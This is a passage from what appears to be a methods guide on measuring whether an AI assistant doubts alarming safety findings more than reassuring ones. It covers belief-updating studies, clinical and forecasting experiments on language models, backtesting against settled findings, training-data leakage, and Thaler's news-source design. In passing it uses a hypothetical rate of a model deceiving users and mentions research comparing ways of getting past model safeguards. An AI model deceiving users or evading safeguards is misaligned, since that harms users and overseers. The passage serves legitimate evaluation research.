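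Shah and colleagues also tested pleasant events. If people favor good news, they should revise their estimates more when they learn that a pleasant event is more likely than they thought. If the scale causes the asymmetry, they should still revise more when the true figure is low, which is bad news for a pleasant event. Participants revised more on bad news, as the scale explanation predicts.

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, answered with a simulation of people who had no preferences. It generated random first estimates and moved each one a random part of the way toward the true rate. With the mostly low rates that Shah and colleagues had used, all 1,000 simulated experiments showed a significant bias, optimistic for misfortunes and pessimistic for pleasant events. When the rates centred on 50%, only 5% of the simulations did, as expected from false positives.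 Garrett and Sharot then ran an experiment with 142 participants and rates centred on 50%. For unpleasant events, people moved their estimates 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. For pleasant events, the figures were 8.7 and 7.8.

Both sides therefore agree that skewed rates can make updating look biased when it isn't. They disagree about whether any bias remains after correcting for this. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* compared 27 participants with simulated Bayesian readers who had the same starting beliefs. The participants moved about one point further on good news, but the Bayesian readers moved about one point further on bad news, so using equal movement as the standard would have understated the participants' optimism. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, found that priors could account for the asymmetry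 when people estimated risks for the population, but not for themselves. Judging safety findings, as an assistant does, is usually more like estimating risks for the population.

Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, tested neutral events, where people have no reason to prefer either answer. Across three preregistered versions with 300 participants, they still found apparently biased updating, though the results varied with the sample and the method of analysis. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, attributed this to skewed event rates and the analysis, and found no asymmetry in a new study of 100 people. Their table of Burton and colleagues' results also shows that the choice of measure matters. In the pooled data, subtracting people's updates from the Bayesian updates gave a clear asymmetry (p = 0.001), but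 dividing one by the other gave a result just short of significance (p = 0.06).

Replications haven't settled the matter, because repeating an experiment also repeats any flaws that could produce a false bias. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues, 2022) again found that healthy people revised their estimates of misfortunes more after good news than after bad, while people with depression did not. The results for pleasant events were inconclusive. The difference between the groups is harder to explain by flaws in the experiment, unless depressed people start from higher estimates and so have different room to revise them. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (Kube, Huhn and Menzel), which studied a hazard to everyone, found a small good-news effect in one sample and none in a second, smaller one.

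Testers can avoid much of this trouble by first running a simulated unbiased reader through the whole test. If the reader's index isn't zero, the items or the analysis need fixing. Testers should also include neutral claims, like the earlier one about semicolons, and choose the measure before seeing any answers.

### A model that moved further when patients got worse

The most detailed test of this kind on a language model uses medical records. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to estimate the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a mechanical ventilator within 24 hours. They took 4,545 points at which a patient's record had gained new data and replaced that data with invented measurements, keeping the patient's earlier state and the model's earlier estimate fixed. In one version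 the patient got worse, with faster breathing, lower blood oxygen and a greater need for supplementary oxygen. In the other, the same measurements improved by the same amounts.

| | Subtle | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in breaths per minute | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Change in blood oxygen, percentage points | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Change in oxygen supply, litres per minute | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Rise in estimated risk when worse, points | 16.4 | 30.9 | 45.2 |
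| Fall in estimated risk when better, points | 11.7 | 18.7 | 25.6 |
| Headroom asymmetry | −0.030 | +0.061 | +0.158 |

The last row is the share of headroom used after worsening minus the share used after improvement, so a positive value means the model responded more to bad news. The asymmetry index uses the opposite sign convention. In percentage points, the model always moved further on worsening evidence. After the headroom correction, it still moved further on worsening evidence when the evidence was moderate or strong, but the difference reversed slightly for subtle evidence. With strong evidence, worsening used the larger share of headroom in 67% of cases and improvement in 27%.

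The model reacted to the measurements, not simply to new text. When the new entry was a note that there were no new measurements, the estimate did not change. When the entry repeated the old measurements, the estimate changed by 0.7 points on average.

It is less clear that the model was biased toward alarm. An unbiased reader has a headroom asymmetry of zero only at 50%, so the starting estimates matter. Their average must have been between 26% and 55%, or the average fall or rise for strong evidence would have gone off the scale. A model that starts at 40% and moves by the average amounts for strong evidence has log-odds shifts of +2.2 and −1.4, a clear tilt toward alarm. If it starts at 30%, the shifts are +2.0 and −2.2, which is nearly even. An unbiased reader with a prior somewhat below 50% would also show the small reversal for subtle evidence.

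Zeng and Zhang divided the cases into four groups by starting estimate. From the lowest group to the highest, the headroom asymmetries for strong evidence were 0.324, 0.046, 0.036 and 0.067. An unbiased reader would score below zero at low starting estimates, so the 0.324 is good evidence that worsening moved the model's odds more there. The small positive value at high starting estimates shows little, because a reader who starts at 80% and treats both results as changing the odds by a factor of 20 would score +0.15 without any bias.

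Equal changes in a measurement also may not be equally strong evidence. A rise from 20 to 34 breaths a minute is dangerous, but an equal fall, to 6, isn't an improvement, because it is far below the range of 12 to 20 that Zeng and Zhang treat as normal elsewhere in the paper. Blood oxygen of 97% can fall by 7 points but can't rise by 7, and a patient who gets no extra oxygen can't need less. The experiment kept its measurements within physiological limits, so many of the strong improvements were probably smaller than the matching deteriorations. This could explain why the asymmetry grew with the strength of the evidence, because subtle improvements would more often have fitted within the limits.

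Safety evaluations have the same problem. If a model deceived users in 3% of conversations before an update, the rate can rise by 10 points but fall by at most 3. Swapping the "before" and "after" labels, as in the customer-service pair, avoids this problem.

In a further test, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data fixed and changed only the earlier estimate that the model saw. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26.2 points. In a second group of patients, for whom the model predicted the need for drugs that raise blood pressure, the increase was 24.5 points. The new estimate should not change if the earlier one reflects only data the model can already see, but it should rise by the full 80 points if the earlier one is a genuine prior and the new data are uninformative. The model's response was in between, so a tester who writes "assume a prior of 50%" into a prompt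 can't be sure that the assistant will reason from 50%.

The same pull appeared when the model saw its own real estimates. Its error was larger in 46% of cases and smaller in 30% than when it didn't see the earlier estimate. Errors also grew more often than they shrank in all seven other models tested. Warning Qwen3-8B that the earlier assessment might be wrong weakened the pull by 1.3 points but made its predictions slightly less accurate. These results are a good reason to collect each estimate in a separate conversation.

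The tests with matched evidence and supplied priors used only Qwen3-8B, which ranked patients by risk barely better than chance (0.545, where 0.5 is guessing). Leading models may behave differently, and none of the data concern AI safety.

### Slot machines and forecasts

An earlier experiment found a tilt in the other direction. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3, now long outdated, choose repeatedly between two imaginary slot machines. They then fitted a standard model of learning to its choices:

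new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The learning rate was 0.87 when a machine paid more than expected and 0.10 when it paid less. If the model's estimate of a machine's value was 25 cents, a 50-cent win would raise it to about 47 cents, while a loss would lower it only to about 22 cents.

Claude gave more weight to evidence that its own choice had been right, not to good news in general. When it also saw what the other machine would have paid, it learned more from that machine's losses than from its wins. When someone else made the choice, the asymmetry disappeared. Artificial agents that Schubert and colleagues trained specifically for such tasks developed the same asymmetry, which suggests that it can help an agent earn rewards.

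If current assistants do something similar, their bias would depend on what they had recommended. An assistant might give too little weight to evidence that a safeguard fails if it had proposed the safeguard, or to evidence that the safeguard works if it had argued against it. A tester could compare results on the same pairs after asking the assistant to recommend release, after asking it to recommend against release, and with no prior recommendation.

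Forecasting questions provide more realistic evidence. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) assembled 1,613 pairs, each matching a question from the forecasting site Metaculus with news that appeared later. They compared how much six small open models changed their forecasts after reading the news with how much the site's human forecasters changed theirs over the same period. The models changed their forecasts too little, and their stated probabilities matched the direction of the human change (up, down or still) in only 22% to 35% of cases.

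The comparison puts the models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because they were given one headline while the humans could react to everything that happened between the two dates. But giving the models all the collected news from that period didn't help, and it made the larger ones worse. The models also answered on a ten-point scale, so they could not express a change from 62% to 65%, which would count as a rise among the humans. When Yuan and colleagues asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model matched the humans 49% of the time.

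The human benchmark is useful for testing asymmetry because nobody has to calculate the likelihood ratio of a news story. But forecasters may be biased themselves, and an assistant that copied them would look unbiased. An upward move on Metaculus also means only that the event became more likely, so a tester would have to sort the questions by whether the event is harmful or beneficial, then compare the models' shortfalls on alarming and reassuring news.

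### Updates that the starting estimate predicts

An unbiased reader's estimate should stay the same on average, and mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. He and colleagues (2025) used it to define the Martingale score, which needs no knowledge of the right answers. The tester collects many estimates from before and after a model considers a question and fits a line:

update = intercept + slope × prior

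The score is the slope of the line relating the update to the prior. For a Bayesian it should be zero, since nobody should be able to predict the update from the prior. A positive slope means that high estimates tend to rise and low ones to fall, so the model is entrenching its initial view. A negative slope means that estimates drift toward the middle.

The score can miss a directional tilt, because a tilt mainly affects the intercept. If an assistant's estimate of danger falls by 5 points on average at every prior, the slope is zero. In a more realistic case, the evaluation with 80% accuracy tests many models, and the assistant responds correctly to reassuring results but only doubles the odds after alarming ones. Its estimate falls on average by 5.3 points from a prior of 20%, by 6.7 points from 50% and by 3.6 points from 80%. The slope through these points is only 0.03, although the assistant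 gives alarms half the weight they deserve on the log-odds scale. The tilt would show up in the average fall, which is about 5 points.

The slope and the average are meaningful only if alarming and reassuring results appear in the test as often as they do in reality. Matched pairs don't meet this condition, because the tester shows one alarming result for every reassuring one whatever the prior. An unbiased reader of such pairs moves up by 6.7 points on average from a prior of 10%, and down by the same amount from a prior of 90%. The resulting slope of −0.17 would be mistaken for drift toward the middle. The tester should use the asymmetry index for matched pairs and the Martingale score for unselected findings.

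Drift toward 50% can also look like a directional bias in the index. Suppose an assistant halves the log-odds of its prior before adding the evidence, a habit psychologists call base-rate neglect. Starting at 10%, it moves to 57% after the alarming result and 7.7% after the reassuring one, while an unbiased reader would move to 31% and 2.7%. The index is −2.2, a large apparent tilt toward alarm. With the same habit, the index is +2.2 at a prior of 90% and zero at 50%. The effect therefore cancels across pairs with mirrored priors, such as 10% and 90%.

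Neglect of the prior may explain part of the medical result. Qwen3-8B's new estimates depended only weakly on the earlier figure, and its tilt was by far the largest at low starting estimates, where such neglect looks like alarm. But neglect alone would make the headroom asymmetry negative at high starting estimates, and it stayed slightly positive there.

Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026), in *Belief Bias Identification*, shows that such confusions matter in people too. Participants guessed the share of red balls in an urn from two series of draws and reported a whole distribution of beliefs each time. When the analysis allowed for more kinds of error, preference-based biases appeared less common. Some apparent optimism or pessimism came from reactions to streaks, such as expecting a run of red balls to continue. A tester who shows an assistant several studies in one conversation should therefore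 vary their order, so that three alarming results in a row don't produce an effect of their own.

### Stated and sampled probabilities

All these measures require a probability from the model. The tester can ask for a number, ask for "yes" or "no" many times and count the answers, or, with access to the model's internals, read off the probability it gives to each word.

Counting an assistant's yes-or-no answers can create an asymmetry, although it seems more objective than asking for a number. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance of danger and always gives its best guess, so it answers "yes" every time. An alarming result that raises its estimate to 86% leaves all the answers at "yes". An equally strong reassuring result lowers the estimate to 27% and switches all the answers to "no". This assistant is unbiased, but its answer counts change only after reassuring evidence. With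 a prior of 40%, they would change only after alarming evidence.

Even if the answers vary in line with the assistant's estimate, measuring a small probability takes many answers. At 2.7%, 100 answers have a 6% chance of containing no "yes", which would make the measured log-odds infinite. An estimate of 31% from the same number of answers is about three times as precise on the log-odds scale.

Yuan and colleagues compared the probability a model stated with the average probability of all the words in its answer. Neither measure was clearly better. For the best model, the stated probability matched the direction of the human change in 35.3% of cases and the average did in 34.4%. Averaging over the whole answer partly measures the model's confidence in its phrasing, so the probability of the single word "yes" would be a cleaner measure.

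Stated numbers are probably the best main measure for a research assistant, because its user reads and acts on them. They have faults, such as a bias toward round or cautious values, and repeating the question removes only the random part of the error. Asking for the probability of danger in half the conversations and of safety in the other half shows whether the index depends on the wording. A tester with access to word probabilities can also compute the index from those. If only the stated numbers show a tilt, the assistant may have weighed the evidence evenly but reported the result cautiously.

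## Backtesting judgments against findings that were later settled

The tests described so far compare an assistant with an unbiased reader, so the tester has to work out what such a reader would conclude. A backtest instead compares the assistant's judgments with what researchers later established. It can therefore show that unequal doubt was justified, for example if alarming findings in some field turned out to be wrong more often than reassuring ones.

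### Scoring old judgments

The tester picks a past date and collects the findings on a chosen set of claims that researchers had reported by then. The assistant reads each finding as it first appeared, without later corrections, replications or commentary, and gives a probability that it will hold. The tester decides beforehand what "hold" means, for example that an independent replication finds an effect in the same direction and at least half as large. The tester then calculates, separately for alarming and reassuring findings,

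signed error = average probability given − share of findings that held

A negative signed error means the assistant doubted these findings too much, and a positive one means it trusted them too much. The error gap is the error for reassuring findings minus the error for alarming ones. Like the scrutiny gap, it is positive when the assistant doubts alarming findings more, but it measures that doubt relative to what the findings' track record justifies.

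The table shows three invented results, each based on 100 alarming and 100 reassuring findings.

| | Alarming: trusted / held | Reassuring: trusted / held | Signed errors | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts alarms, and half of them fail | 50% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Doubts alarms, and most of them hold | 50% / 75% | 80% / 80% | −25 and 0 | +25 |
| Trusts both equally, and half of alarms fail | 65% / 50% | 65% / 80% | +15 and −15 | −30 |

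The assistant gives the same probabilities in the first two rows, but the outcomes differ, so its extra doubt about alarms is calibrated in the first row and excessive in the second. The assistant in the third row believes too many alarms and too few reassurances, although it looks fair because it trusts both kinds of finding equally.

With 100 findings of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the gap of +25 runs from about +13 to +37. With ten of each kind, it would run from about −12 to +62, so the tester couldn't be sure that the assistant was biased.

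A signed error of zero also doesn't show that the assistant can tell findings that held from those that failed. In the first row, it might have given every alarming finding 50%, or it might have given 80% to those that held and 20% to those that failed. The Brier score distinguishes these cases by averaging the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the finding held, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and the first set of probabilities scores 0.25 while the second scores 0.04.

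### Climate scientists and the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, reviewed comparisons of past projections with later measurements and concluded that climate scientists tend toward understatement, although critics often accuse them of alarmism. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". In their view, scientific norms such as restraint and dispassion lead scientists to demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for less alarming ones.

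Much of their evidence comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its 2001 report projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. In 2007, summer sea ice in the Arctic shrank further than any model in that year's IPCC report had predicted.

The 2007 report also projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. This range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of the polar ice sheets, because the scientists had no reliable model of it. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Several scientists who wrote the report told Brysse and colleagues that excluding the acceleration was the best judgment possible at the time. But readers who saw only the range could easily have assumed that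 the omitted risk was zero. An assistant that leaves a poorly measured hazard out of its summary could mislead readers in the same way.

Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists, including Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole. He suggested that for many scenarios the scientists' own best guesses were worse than those in the IPCC report. Part of the reason may be what happened after NASA warned in 1992 that a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

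The comparisons give mixed results. Brysse and colleagues report an analysis in which Roger Pielke Jr. compared the IPCC's projections with later measurements. The first IPCC report projected more warming and sea level rise than occurred. The temperature projections in the next three reports, taken together, matched the measurements. The sea rose faster than projected in two of the three reports he checked for sea level, but a forecaster with no bias would have a 50% chance of guessing too low at least twice in three independent tries.

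The underestimates are also not independent. Melting ice and warming oceans both raise the sea level, so an error about either one also causes an error about sea level. Several of the comparisons used much of the same data. More than half of the years from 1993 to 2006 had already passed when the 2001 report came out, so the measurements only partly test its forecast. Brysse and colleagues make a good case that the IPCC underestimated ice loss and sea level, but a weaker case that climate scientists tend to underestimate in general.

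### Two estimates revised in 2026

AI research already produces findings that a backtest could use. METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A longer horizon is an alarming finding about the risk of AI systems causing harm by acting on their own.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated these figures. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and an unnecessary penalty had made the curves too shallow (METR, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). This overstated the task length at which the strongest models succeed 50% of the time, and the correction cut their time horizons by up to 20%. It would also have lowered the estimated growth in time horizons, because the mistake had tended to reduce the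 horizons of weak models.

A reader who had doubted the January figures as too alarming was right in this respect. But the mistake had also generally made METR's figures for the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time too low. Correcting it was therefore reassuring about one measure and alarming about the other. A backtest has to specify both the measure and the version of the figures, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists two versions with different sets of tasks.

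The tester must also specify how accurate a figure has to be to count as having held. METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in both directions. The January figures held after the correction if the standard is accuracy to within a factor of two, but some failed if it is 10%. Other reasonable methods change the results further. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes with all tasks included, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available ones.

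In January, before the correction, one of the main time horizon researchers wrote for METR that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. That was a good reason to expect a revision, but not to expect one in a particular direction. A backtest could therefore have the assistant estimate both the probability that METR would lower the figure by at least 10% and the probability that it would raise it by at least 10%.

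In the second case, by contrast, the earlier estimate was too reassuring, at least by the standard of the later one. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which means growth by a factor of 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, its internal estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends.

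AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Researchers can therefore backtest judgments about whether AISI's next estimate would be shorter than eight months, because the answer is known, but not yet judgments about how fast the ability is actually growing.

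An assistant that doubted only the alarming figure in each case would have been right about METR's 50% horizons and wrong about AISI's doubling time, and the reverse is true of one that doubted only the reassuring figure. Two cases are far too few to reveal a bias, but they show why a backtest should include revisions in both directions.

### What models make of settled science

Researchers have tested language models on findings from other fields that experts later overturned, confirmed or graded. These experiments didn't compare alarming findings with reassuring ones, but a backtest could use their material and methods.

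*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) used a set of 45,134 claims that included a catalogue of 395 medical reversals, which are standard practices that a randomised trial later overturned. About 20,600 of the claims had a grade for the strength of their evidence. When asked for the grade, 22 open models did no better than chance. Probes of the models' activations did better, with a median score of 72 where guessing would score 50. Most of that signal came from the wording of the claims, and it did not carry over to new topics or other grading systems.

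The reversals alone would not make a good backtest, because all of them are claims that failed, and an assistant that doubted everything would get every one right. They are also mostly claims that a practice was worth using, so they include many failed reassurances and few failed alarms. Adding claims that held up creates another problem if they come from a different source, because a model could then recognize the source instead of judging the evidence. In Tayebi Arasteh's data, every true claim with the highest grade came from one set of public health recommendations, and every false one was a reversal, so a model could separate them by writing style. A tester should therefore take the findings that held and those that failed from the same source.

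Systematic reviews, which combine all the studies on a question, could provide both. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) wrote 284 questions based on 100 reviews by Cochrane, a medical research organisation. They gave 24 models the studies behind each review and asked whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, or whether the evidence was uncertain or insufficient. DeepSeek V3, the strongest model, matched the review on 62% of the questions. The models were more accurate when the evidence was stronger, and Polzak and colleagues found that all of them lacked skepticism toward low-quality findings.

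Neither the error gap nor the scrutiny gap reveals this general credulity, so the tester should also report both signed errors. The tester could turn the reviews into a backtest by showing the assistant one early study and asking how likely the later review is to agree with it. Classifying each outcome as harmful or beneficial would then show whether the assistant judged early alarms and early reassurances equally well.

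Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, measured something close to a signed error. They collected 8,094 statements from recent IPCC reports and asked models to guess the confidence level that scientists had assigned to each statement in a test set of 300. The best model without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for people without expertise in climate science. On a scale from 0 (low confidence) to 3 (very high), its guesses were 0.07 too high on average. Llama 3 70B's were 0.44 too high, and nearly all the models erred upward. In a separate test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, allowing more reasoning made the overconfidence worse, so a tester should allow the same amount of reasoning for every finding.

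Splitting the IPCC statements into alarming and reassuring ones would show whether models overrate one kind more than the other. However, a confidence level is a group of experts' judgment at the time, not evidence of whether the statement turned out to be true. If Brysse and colleagues are right that such groups tend to understate alarming findings, a model that matched the IPCC perfectly would share that bias and still get a perfect score.

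Models can also predict results before they see them. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) showed models matched pairs of neuroscience abstracts, one real and one with the result changed. They counted the version whose text was less surprising to the model as its choice. The models, which are now long outdated, chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. If the abstracts were about AI safety, a tester could compare how often an assistant wrongly rejected true alarming results with how often it wrongly rejected true reassuring ones.

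A high score on such a test doesn't show that a model weighs evidence as a scientist would. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also did very well on the same abstracts, which suggests that general patterns in the text are enough to score well. Assigning high probability to a text is different from telling a user that its result is credible, so a tester should also ask the assistant to state its judgment.

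Predicting results in AI research seems harder. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and asked which had worked better. Without special training, the leading models of the day were right about half the time. After Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs, it was right on 77% of 1,585 new ones. On 45 pairs about language models, it was right on 64.4% and panels of experts on 48.9%, a difference of only seven pairs. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training much smaller models for a similar task.

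Wen and colleagues checked their system for bias by comparing its accuracy on pairs split by a feature that shouldn't matter, such as whether the longer or shorter idea had won. The same method would work with pairs split by whether the correct answer was alarming or reassuring. Classifying the pairs takes care, because the most common error that human checkers found in the data was a result scored in the wrong direction. Whether a high success rate for attacks counts as good or bad depends on whether the paper is about attacking models or defending them.

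### When the assistant already knows the outcome

A backtest works only if the assistant doesn't know how the finding was settled. Learning the outcome from training data or a search (leakage) makes the assistant's judgment look better than it was. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways this can happen.

Searches limited to an earlier date can return pages edited since then. The search engine also ranks old pages using more recent information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, the results were about American politics, although that date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Old data can also disappear. In 2002, the energy company Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer show the original figures.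 For a backtest of safety findings, the tester should therefore save the first version of each report and give the assistant only a fixed set of documents from the time.

A model's stated cutoff, the date its training data is supposed to end, is not fully reliable. When a prompt gave a later cutoff, a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 seemed to have information about a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that November. This may have been a guess, because the meeting was already under discussion in October. Paleka and colleagues suggest using only outcomes from at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or from after the model's release.

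A common check for leakage is whether a model does better on questions settled before its cutoff than after it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can't detect leakage reliably. They tested five leading models on questions settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised any answer. Four of the five still did better on the older questions. Training data from just before the cutoff helps a model predict events soon after it, which produces the same pattern as leakage. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either.

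This weakens one of Luo and colleagues' checks. They found that models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on papers from later that year, and took this as a sign that memory had not helped. They also checked for text that a model predicted suspiciously well. But for models with known training data, this measure gave similar results for papers inside and outside that data, so it may have been unable to detect memorised papers.

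Leakage affects the signed error in a predictable way. Zhang and Stadie model a leaky answer as a mixture of the model's honest judgment and the true outcome:

stated probability = (1 − w) × honest probability + w × outcome

Here w is how much the assistant relies on leaked information, from 0 to 1. If w is the same for every finding, leakage multiplies the signed error by 1 − w. In the second row of the earlier table, an assistant with w = 0.5 would trust alarming findings 62.5% on average, and its error gap would be +12.5 instead of +25. Its Brier score would improve even more, because leakage would cut each squared error to a quarter.

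Leakage can also create a gap. In Zhang and Stadie's model, it is strongest for surprising outcomes that the training data covered well. Suppose an assistant trusts both alarming and reassuring findings 25 points too little, but partly remembers how the alarming ones turned out because the press wrote more about them. If that memory halves the error, its signed errors are −12.5 for alarming findings and −25 for reassuring ones. The error gap is −12.5, so the assistant seems more skeptical of reassuring findings, although it is equally skeptical of both.

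Zhang and Stadie cite research that found that telling a model to ignore what it knows fails to suppress recall. They recommend two other methods. One is to look for a sudden jump in the model's error exactly at the cutoff, since its accuracy should decline gradually if it isn't recalling outcomes. The other is to run the same backtest on a related model with an earlier cutoff, which can't have seen any of the outcomes, and subtract its change over time from the tested model's. Testers should apply either method to alarming and reassuring findings separately.

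The surest protection is to ask the assistant about findings that nobody has settled yet, store the answers and wait. Paleka and colleagues call this the ideal method but note that it can take months or years. In AI research the wait may sometimes be short. For example, AISI revised its doubling time estimate after about three months.

### Which findings get settled

Even without leakage, a backtest can mislead if the settled findings differ from the unsettled ones. Alarming and reassuring findings often take different amounts of time to settle. One clear incident can confirm a warning that deployed models will cause a certain kind of harm, but a reassurance that they won't cause it stays unsettled as long as the harm could still happen.

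Suppose researchers issue 100 warnings that a certain failure will occur within five years, and 40 come true, spread evenly over the period. After two years, 16 have come true and the other 84 are unsettled. A backtest that uses only settled warnings includes just those 16, so an assistant that correctly gave each warning a 40% chance gets a signed error of −60. If researchers also issued 100 reassurances over the same five years, each with a 60% chance of holding, the only ones settled after two years are the 16 that failed. The same assistant, having correctly given each reassurance a 60% chance, gets a signed error of +60. Its error gap is +120, even though all its probabilities were correct.

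Paleka and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the model can work out the answer from the fact that the tester can already score it. If someone asks in 2026 whether an event will happen by 2040 and already knows the answer, it must be yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting set had such giveaways, as did at least 10% in another. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions that the tester could have settled by now whatever the answer turned out to be. For the five-year warnings, that means waiting until the five years are over.

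The distortion can also run in the opposite direction, so that the settled alarms include too many false ones. Researchers may take weeks to withdraw an alarm caused by a software error but years to confirm a true alarm about a slow harm. An assistant that doubted alarms too much would then look well calibrated.

Some alarming findings seem false because people acted on them. Suppose 100 evaluations each correctly find a dangerous flaw in a model, developers fix 60 of the flaws before release, and the other 40 cause harm. A tester who scores the findings by whether harm followed will count only 40% of them as correct. An assistant that rightly gave each finding a 95% chance of being correct would then get a signed error of +55 percentage points and look far too easily alarmed. The tester can avoid this by scoring a claim about the version the researchers tested, such as "this model gives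 working attack instructions when asked in this way". Another team can check that claim after the fix if the developer has kept the old version.

Few safety findings meet these conditions. If half the alarming findings and 80% of the reassuring ones hold up, a tester needs about 320 of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting an error gap of 10 points. The findings also have to be independent, and findings about AI often aren't. If AI progresses faster than most people expect, many alarming findings about its abilities will hold up together, and an assistant that believes every alarm will appear to have excellent judgment. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar gamble, in which a forecaster picks one winner of an election and bases every other forecast on that guess. Settled findings from medicine or climate science could enlarge the sample, but an assistant that is calibrated about medicine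 may not be calibrated about AI.

The person who decides whether a matter is settled may also be biased. A judge who demands more evidence for alarms will leave many true ones unsettled, which excludes them from the test. Judges can guard against this by applying criteria written in advance to descriptions that hide which answer is alarming. The tester should also publish how many findings of each kind the judges left unsettled. Whether a claim proved right can also depend on how it is worded. NASA's warning about the Arctic was wrong if it meant that a large ozone hole would open in the spring of 1992, but right if it meant that one could form there after a cold enough winter, as happened in 2011.

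## Separating a strong prior from a directional bias

A backtest can show that an assistant trusts alarming findings too little, but not whether the cause is a mistaken prior or a biased reading of the evidence. Matched pairs can't show the cause either unless the tester knows the assistant's prior. The economist Michael Thaler avoided this problem by giving people information that should leave an unbiased reader's trust in its source unchanged, whatever the reader believed beforehand.

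### Messages about a median

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) asked people factual questions about politically charged subjects such as crime, immigration and climate change. Each person first gave a median estimate, a figure they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message either that the answer was above their estimate or that it was below. The message came from a randomly chosen source, either "True News", which was always correct, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants then estimated the probability that their message came from True News.

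For someone who has given their true median, the two sources are equally likely to send either message:

P("above", if from True News) = P(answer is above the median) = 1/2

P("above", if from Fake News) = P(answer is below the median) = 1/2

The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message is no evidence about its source. A Bayesian who thought both sources equally likely should still think so after reading either "above" or "below". This is true of experts and of people who guessed wildly. If someone trusts one message more than the other, their prior about the subject can't justify the difference.

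The preprint *The Fake News Effect* (2020) reports results for 987 people, 897 of whom had a preferred political party. On average, they thought a message was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true when it favoured their party's position than when it went against it (95% confidence interval about 7.9 to 10.3).

The design works only if people report their real medians. Suppose someone shades their estimate toward the middle and privately thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer is above it. They should rate a message saying "above" as 60% likely to be true and one saying "below" as 40% likely, a difference of 20 points without any bias. A 54.6% chance that the answer lay on the party's side of the estimate would be enough to produce Thaler's 9.1-point difference. The experiment therefore included checks for misreported medians and a neutral topic for comparison.

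*Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) used this design for a comparison much closer to alarming and reassuring findings. More than 1,500 people answered questions about topics such as infant mortality, deaths in armed conflicts and the five-year survival rate for children with a certain leukaemia. For the leukaemia question, "above" was good news and "below" was bad news. Overall, people rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, with a confidence interval of about −1.6 to +1.2. Neither people whose first estimates were optimistic nor those whose first estimates were pessimistic trusted good news more than bad news, so the near-zero average doesn't appear to result from the two groups cancelling each other out.

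The method could detect a bias where there was one. In the same research, people trusted messages that favoured their party 5.3 points more, and messages saying they had done better than expected on a task 8.5 points more. So people favoured pleasant conclusions about their party or themselves, but not pleasant conclusions in general.

### The same test with a deception rate

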